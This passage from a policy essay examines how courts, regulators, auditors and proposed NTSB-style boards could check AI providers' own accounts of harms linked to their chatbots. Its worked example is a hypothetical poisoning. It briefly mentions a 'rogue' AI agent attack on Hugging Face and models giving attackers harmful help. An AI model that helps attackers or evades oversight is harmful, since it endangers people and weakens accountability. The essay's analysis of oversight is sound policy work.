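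Soelberg's estate sued separately in federal court. OpenAI wanted that case dismissed because of the one in state court, but Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that he wrote that whether the model caused Adams' death was "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it caused her son's suicide. A single finding that the model "did not cause the incident" would therefore be too vague. The model might have strengthened Soelberg's fear of his mother without making him more likely to kill himself, or the reverse.

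The Adams case has since joined a group of lawsuits that California's courts are handling together. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts twelve cases in the February order creating the group. One is the suit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, whose chats they quoted in their complaint. In November 2025, OpenAI replied that the parents had selected portions that needed more context, and it filed the transcripts under seal. OpenAI may have been right, but the public couldn't check its reply against the transcripts. At a trial, either side could ask for the rest of a conversation that the other had quoted.

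### If the case is criminal

The man in the poisoning would probably face trial for murder before the family's lawsuit reached a jury. His guilt would depend little on how much the model helped, because he would be guilty of poisoning his colleagues whether he learned how from a chatbot or a book. Prosecutors would use the chats mostly to show that he had planned the poisoning.

In a criminal case, prosecutors would have to prove the charge beyond reasonable doubt, and the defendant would have a constitutional right to confront the witnesses against him. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors couldn't rely on laboratory certificates to prove that a substance was cocaine, and that the analysts had to testify. A report that the provider wrote for the police would probably need a live witness too. Routine logs generally wouldn't, because they aren't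 made for use at trial.

Prosecutors must give the defence any important favourable evidence they have, but this doesn't cover files that only the provider holds. A defendant's lawyers could ask the court to subpoena those files. Courts have often held that the Stored Communications Act stops defendants from getting other people's messages this way, which could matter if the defendant claimed that someone else had used his account or a linked one. Global News reports that the judge in the Tumbler Ridge ruling found that OpenAI hadn't shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. If other courts decide that it doesn't apply, defendants will have one fewer obstacle, but the police will lose the Act's quick way of making a provider preserve chats for 90 days.

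If prosecutors charged the provider, the value of its finding would depend on the charge. *Burrage v. United States* (2014) concerned a dealer who sold heroin to a man who then died with several drugs in his body. Federal law sets a longer sentence if death "results" from the sale. Medical experts could say that the heroin had contributed, but not that the man would have lived without it, and the Supreme Court held that this wasn't enough for the longer sentence. Under a law of that kind, even an 80 per cent chance that the harm wouldn't have happened without the model would leave a reasonable doubt.

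A finding of "limited uplift" would be a poor defence to an accomplice charge of the kind Florida's attorney general has raised against OpenAI, because such a charge depends on knowledge and intent rather than on how much the model helped.

### When the judge chooses the expert

In American trials, each side normally hires its own experts, but in a German civil case the judge usually chooses the expert and sets the questions. The parties can question that expert and can object to one who seems biased. A report that one party commissioned counts as part of that party's argument, so the provider's finding would have roughly the same status as its lawyers' submissions.

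This addresses the conflict of interest more directly than cross-examination does, but it doesn't solve the problem of access to the provider's records. Litigants in Germany have much weaker rights to demand each other's documents. A judge can order a company to produce particular records, but the family may not know that a filter score or a reviewer's note exists. Even a neutral toxicologist appointed by the court could be working from chats the provider selected.

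An American family would have a better chance of getting the full record, but the court would then hear two hired experts disagree about it. Federal judges can also appoint a neutral expert under Rule 706, though they seldom do. In the poisoning case, a judge could wait until the provider had handed over its logs and then ask a neutral toxicologist what they showed.

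## What can regulators demand, and who should choose and pay the reviewer?

A court gets a provider's records only after someone has sued, often long after the harm. A regulator could ask for them in the first weeks, while most of the chats still exist. In the hypothetical poisoning case, where the woman died determines whether the provider would have to tell a regulator anything.

### What a provider has to report

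In the European Union, a provider would probably have to report a death linked to a customer's misuse of its model. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. An incident is serious if an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to a death, and the definition makes no exception for misuse by a customer.

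The Act comes with a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. The code gives a company ten days to report a death, or two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The company also has to describe the inputs and outputs that contributed and any way the user got around its safeguards, and keep the records for at least five years.

However, the company has to report only if it knows or reasonably suspects that its model led to the death. A provider that has already concluded its model contributed nothing to the death may decide it has nothing to report, and the regulator might then never see the finding it most needs to check.

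If the Commission does hear of the death, it can demand documents, test the model or appoint independent experts to test it, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has had these powers since August 2026. But it doesn't have to re-examine a company's account of any particular death.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Their providers must report serious incidents to a national authority and investigate them. They must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause. This rule would be useful for chatbots, which companies update often. But general chatbots usually aren't high-risk systems, and the duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 at the earliest.

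California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers have 24 hours to alert an authority. Misuse by a customer counts as such an incident only if it is catastrophic, meaning that a model materially contributed to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, for example by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. The poisoning, the Florida State University shooting and Tumbler Ridge fall far below those thresholds.

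The definition also excludes information that was "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. Suppose a biological attack killed 60 people, and the provider believed that everything its model had told the attacker was in scientific journals. The provider could conclude that the law didn't require a report. A court might disagree, since advice on fixing one person's mistakes isn't in any journal. But the provider could still rely on the information being public, which is weak evidence about uplift, and never tell California about the model's part.

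SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. The Office of Emergency Services reviews the reports it receives, but the law doesn't provide for an inspector to read the logs. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours.

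Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, said in July that such state laws largely ask companies to write their own safety plans and follow them, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026).

In September 2026, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and other major AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that commits them to independent external auditors. Senator Richard Blumenthal pointed out that companies could stop being "morally bound" by it (Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

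| Rule | Does it cover the poisoning? | Who receives the report? | Who could check the provider's conclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and code of practice | Probably | The AI Office | The Commission, if it chooses to |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Only if the system were high-risk, and not yet | A national authority | The national authority |
| California's SB 53 | No, too few victims | Office of Emergency Services | Nobody in particular, though the attorney general can sue over violations |
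| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No, too few victims | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Nobody in particular, though the attorney general can sue over violations |
| White House accord | It creates no legal duty | Nobody has a legal right to one | External auditors, if the company keeps its promise |

Congress hasn't passed a general law on reporting AI incidents, though members have introduced several bills. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require reports to the Department of Commerce within seven days, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The bill's examples are mostly stolen models and dangerous things that models do or could do, so it's unclear whether the bill would cover a crime by a customer.

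The AI Kill Switch Act would require incident reports to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, although its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test.

The FRONTIER Act, probably the bill with the widest reach, would make developers report safety incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). As introduced, it would have stopped states from adding their own audit and reporting duties. Lori Trahan, the Democrat who co-wrote it, is now rewriting it to keep stricter state laws and expand incident reporting. Her Republican co-author hasn't agreed to the changes, but she may go ahead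 without him because the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Under all these rules, the regulator starts from the provider's own account. The usual remedy is an outside auditor, but an auditor who wants the provider to hire them again has a conflict of interest too. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

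Many factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report the results to the state regulator. Each factory chose its auditor, negotiated the fee and paid it. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants and randomly picked 233 to use it for two years. It changed four things:

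1. The plant no longer chose its auditor, who came by random assignment.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee.
3. Independent technical staff went back and re-measured a random sample of the auditor's readings.
4. In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but according to the re-measurements, the true figure was 59 per cent. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit.

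A clean report was about as uninformative as the provider's denial in the invented poisoning case. Of 100 plants, 59 broke the limit and auditors reported seven. Even if all seven reports were right, 52 of the other 93 plants were violators, so a clean report lowered the chance that a plant was breaking the limit from 59 per cent to 56 at best.

Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary), and the worst polluters made most of the cuts. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests the old arrangement was more to blame for the false reports than the auditors' characters, which is what the Institute of Medicine committee said about conflicts of interest in general.

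The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show how much each one helped. Chimney emissions are also much easier to check than an uplift finding. If an auditor reports 140 units and someone else measures 300 the next day, there is good reason to question the auditor's report. But two teams can honestly disagree about how much a model helped a poisoner, and nobody knows the right answer well enough to base a bonus on it.

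The Gujarat system should transfer better to questions about records and conduct, because a second reviewer with the same logs can check whether the employee in week three opened one conversation or all of them. If a second team re-examined one finding in five, a reviewer who softened ten findings would have an 89 per cent chance of having at least one re-examined.

### Who chooses and pays AI reviewers now

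AI companies mostly choose their own reviewers. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first "embedded evaluator", an outsider who works inside the company with access like an employee's. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and has run a joint business group with it since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

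If Accenture earned $1 million from reviewing Anthropic and $50 million from selling services with it (both figures are invented), Accenture would have a lot to lose from a harsh review. Anthropic says the rules on funding and access aren't settled yet, and it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

A reviewer who takes no fee can still depend on the company for access, as METR has acknowledged it does. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish authority over an evaluation's design, which includes what to test and how to judge the results, from authority over its infrastructure, meaning the computing power, data, money and access to models.

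They applied this framework to 12 African AI evaluation projects and found that teams that controlled the design but not the infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence. The sample is small and none of the projects investigated a harm, but the distinction fits the Hugging Face investigation well. METR had its own donors, but OpenAI supplied the transcripts, the credits and the model that did most of the analysis. OpenAI also had a say in the design. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), citing The New York Times, complained in a letter to OpenAI that the company had "dictated the terms of the audit".

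Donors can also have views about AI. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism. Many members of this philanthropic movement worry that AI could cause a catastrophe, and an evaluator with that worry might be too ready to find that a model had helped an attacker. I think the concern is fair, but it is a reason to use reviewers with different views and funders rather than to prefer reviewers paid by the provider.

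*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor, and serious incidents would trigger extra reviews. An "auditor of auditors" could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, much as a US board has overseen the accountants of public companies since the Enron scandal. These safeguards are sensible, though many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI and might benefit from a larger market for audits.

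They also grade audits on four assurance levels, placing the best current practice at the first and considering the top two not yet feasible. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and only at the highest could auditors rule out serious deception by the company. An investigation of the poisoning could therefore be about as thorough as today's methods allow and still miss a lie by the company.

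The paper calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit. A version of the Gujarat system would be fairly simple. Each provider would pay a levy into a pool in proportion to its revenue. After a death, a regulator would pick a reviewer at random from an accredited list and pay the reviewer a fixed fee from the pool.

I expect that taking the choice of reviewer away from the provider would matter more than changing who pays, though the Gujarat experiment can't settle this. The provider can pay without gaining much influence if a regulator picks the reviewer and sets the fee. But a reviewer picked by the provider still has a reason to please it, even if the money comes from a pool.

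Random assignment also needs a reasonably long list of reviewers. If only three teams can investigate a biological attack and one has just worked for the provider, the provider only needs to stay on good terms with the other two.

Lawmakers have proposed several ways to build such a list. In July, six members of the House proposed having auditors accredited by the Department of Commerce examine the most powerful models (Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026)). In California, AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by auditors.

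California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have private organisations certify AI models and would give certified developers some protection in injury lawsuits. That protection would make a favourable review much more valuable. If developers could choose their certifier, certifiers would have to compete for their business, and one that refused certification too often might lose clients. In the poisoning case, a certificate from a lenient organisation could also weaken the family's claim.

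### Letting the government do it

A government institute doesn't need a provider as a client. The obvious American candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Department of Commerce. But in June 2026 Congress still hadn't authorised it by law, and a draft House bill proposed to do so and allow it $100 million a year (FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*). The centre was called the US AI Safety Institute until the commerce secretary renamed it in 2025. Since a secretary could rename it so easily, its priorities may also change with each new secretary.

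Governments have security clearances and their own weapons experts, which would matter greatly after a biological attack. Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, his American AI Security Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models for up to 30 days before release, or 60 with an extension. The agency could learn a model's capabilities this way, but the review would come too early to show what the model had done for a particular attacker.

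A public auditor can test models without an invitation from their providers. In November 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, published the results of covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Within 12 hours, each had produced information that could help someone plan a terrorist attack. OpenAI replied that the testers had used an older version of ChatGPT and that it had made considerable safety improvements since, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings*.

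This reply is reasonable for someone deciding whether today's ChatGPT is safe, but people investigating an attack need to know about the version the attacker used, which may well be an old one. The GAO's approach also can't show what a provider's filters flagged or what its staff did. A government reviewer needs the legal power to get the company's records to find that out.

Governments also have their own interests. They buy AI, want domestic companies to beat foreign ones, and may have to explain why the police missed an attacker. British Columbia, for example, is suing OpenAI, while OpenAI blames the province's police and hospitals. A provincial agency would have been a poor choice as the sole judge of that dispute.

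### How crash investigators use company experts

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aircraft, rail and some road accidents, also needs the help of the companies whose products it examines, so it makes them "parties" to the investigation. A manufacturer's engineers join the working groups that gather facts, alongside people from, say, the airline and the pilots' union. Parties can't send lawyers or insurers.

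The parties also agree not to release information about the investigation without the Board's permission. They can suggest conclusions, but the Board's staff write the analysis, and its members vote on the probable cause.

In March 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a barrier in Mountain View, California, killing its driver, Walter Huang. Tesla became a party to the National Transportation Safety Board's investigation. It then said publicly that the car hadn't detected Huang's hands on the wheel in the six seconds before the crash, and later blamed him for the crash. In April, the Board removed Tesla for releasing information before investigators had checked it. Tesla said it had already decided to leave because the agreement would have kept it from telling the public about Autopilot for more than a year.

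The Board concluded in 2020 that Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane, that Huang hadn't reacted, probably because he was distracted by a game on his phone, and that Tesla's system for checking drivers' attention was ineffective. Tesla had published a fact that supported only the part of this explanation that suited the company.

Under similar rules, the provider in the poisoning case could have lent the investigators engineers to explain its logs and filters. But it couldn't also have announced, a week after the arrest, that its model had added nothing. The NTSB can still subpoena the records of a company it removes from an investigation. The company mainly loses its place in the working groups, where it could have corrected mistakes about its product.

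The rule would put the provider at a disadvantage, because it would have to stay quiet while other people could make wild claims. Cruise had this problem on the night of its accident. The investigators would need to publish basic facts quickly, perhaps within days, so that a company didn't have to choose between staying silent and breaking the agreement.

### Boards for cyber and AI incidents

The Cyber Safety Review Board, which made Microsoft correct its account of the 2023 hack, was meant to do something similar for computer security. President Biden created it by executive order, so it could not subpoena anyone. Its members worked part-time, and some came from large technology and security companies. Critics objected that these members might have to judge their competitors, customers or employers. Members with a conflict could stand aside, but the board then lost their expertise.

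The board also never published a review of the SolarWinds hack, which Biden had ordered it to examine first. In January 2025, the new administration dismissed all the board's members while they were investigating a Chinese operation against American phone companies. A board with its own legal mandate would have been harder to stop.

In a September 2026 Guardian article, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called for a federal investigation board modeled on the NTSB. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes the article at length. They want the board to have the power to compel documents and testimony, examine the AI systems involved, and bring in outside experts such as METR. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face attack had done so with OpenAI's consent.

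Congress has asked for records about that attack but has had trouble getting them. House members complained in a letter published by Representative Casar's office that OpenAI hadn't released the relevant logs. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that members asked for internal incident logs by 24 August and received some of them on 31 August. Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, then sent OpenAI 16 questions. He complained that it had "redacted many important details" from its account, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear at the subcommittee's hearing on 30 September (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

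METR's president, Painter (2026), stressed in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have seen AI systems do. Krishnan reports that he urged companies and the government to tell the public more about incidents, capabilities and how well safeguards work. METR had already proposed that independent researchers lead or review the most serious investigations, with enough access to run the models and analyse training data (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). METR would be a natural candidate for that work, so the proposal also serves its interests.

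Members of Congress introduced two bills to create a board that autumn. Under Senator Ed Markey's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act, the president would appoint five members and the Senate would confirm them (SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*). ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* adds that the board could issue subpoenas, would have to publish its findings, and would run a system for reporting near misses anonymously.

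Two House members, a Republican and a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on 18 November. It would put a board with conflict-of-interest rules for its members inside CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency (Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*). The board would use published criteria to decide whether to open an investigation, and a majority of its members would have to vote for it, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. The board couldn't regulate companies or hold anyone liable.

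Both bills are about cyber incidents. Either kind of board could have investigated the spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted, but it probably couldn't investigate the poisoning, the Florida shooting or a biological attack by someone who had used a chatbot. Police and health officials would investigate such an attack, but no agency would have the specific job of finding out what the model had contributed and whether the provider had acted properly.

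Supporters of an inquiry also disagree about how far it should reach. Arnold and Llerena would limit each investigation to a single incident, to protect companies from open-ended searches. In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, Toh (2026) wants the government to look at systemic failures. In the poisoning, the board could use a narrow inquiry to establish why one employee closed one case. If reviewers had only two minutes for each case, the board might not find that out unless it could also look at other cases from that month.

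### Objections to a board

The NTSB has roughly 400 staff and costs about $140 million a year. An AI board could be much smaller, though it might need a lot of computing power, as the Hugging Face reviewers did. It would be overwhelmed if it investigated every crime involving a chatbot. Its threshold would need to be low enough to include a single death where the model's part is seriously disputed, and it would need the freedom to decline most cases.

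Funding a reviewer may be easier than staffing it. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite its recent fundraising. A government board would probably pay less than METR and far less than OpenAI. The party system would help by lending the board the company's engineers, but the board would still need a few people who could tell when those engineers were wrong.

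Companies also worry about keeping their secrets, and users about keeping their chats private. A board would have to hold both, and after a biological attack it might also hold dangerous instructions. Arnold and Llerena propose legal protection for some confidential information. The board could also read the most sensitive records in a secure room.

A legal mandate doesn't fully protect a board from politicians. In May 2025, President Trump removed the NTSB's vice chair, Alvin Brown, before his term ended. An AI board might be under more pressure, because both parties have strong views about the industry and the companies have a lot of money. Fixed terms, members from both parties and a levy on providers instead of an annual budget would make the board harder to punish for an unwelcome finding, though the levy would also make it harder for Congress to discipline a bad board.

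I think the most serious objection to a board is that it could make providers disclose less. OpenAI and Anthropic publish many misuse cases that no law requires them to reveal. If each published case could lead to a subpoena, they might publish fewer or look less hard for misuse.

Crash investigators deal with this partly by separating their work from liability. American law keeps the NTSB's conclusions about cause out of lawsuits for damages, although lawyers can use much of the factual evidence. The same rule would make a provider's staff more willing to talk about week three. But the dead woman's family couldn't show a jury the board's conclusion that the model had helped cause her death, even if that was the best conclusion available.

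A board could also start an investigation without a report from the provider. If the police found five weeks of chatbot conversations on a poisoning suspect's phone, they could notify the board themselves. The provider would gain nothing by staying quiet, and it couldn't prevent an inquiry by deciding that its model hadn't contributed to the death.
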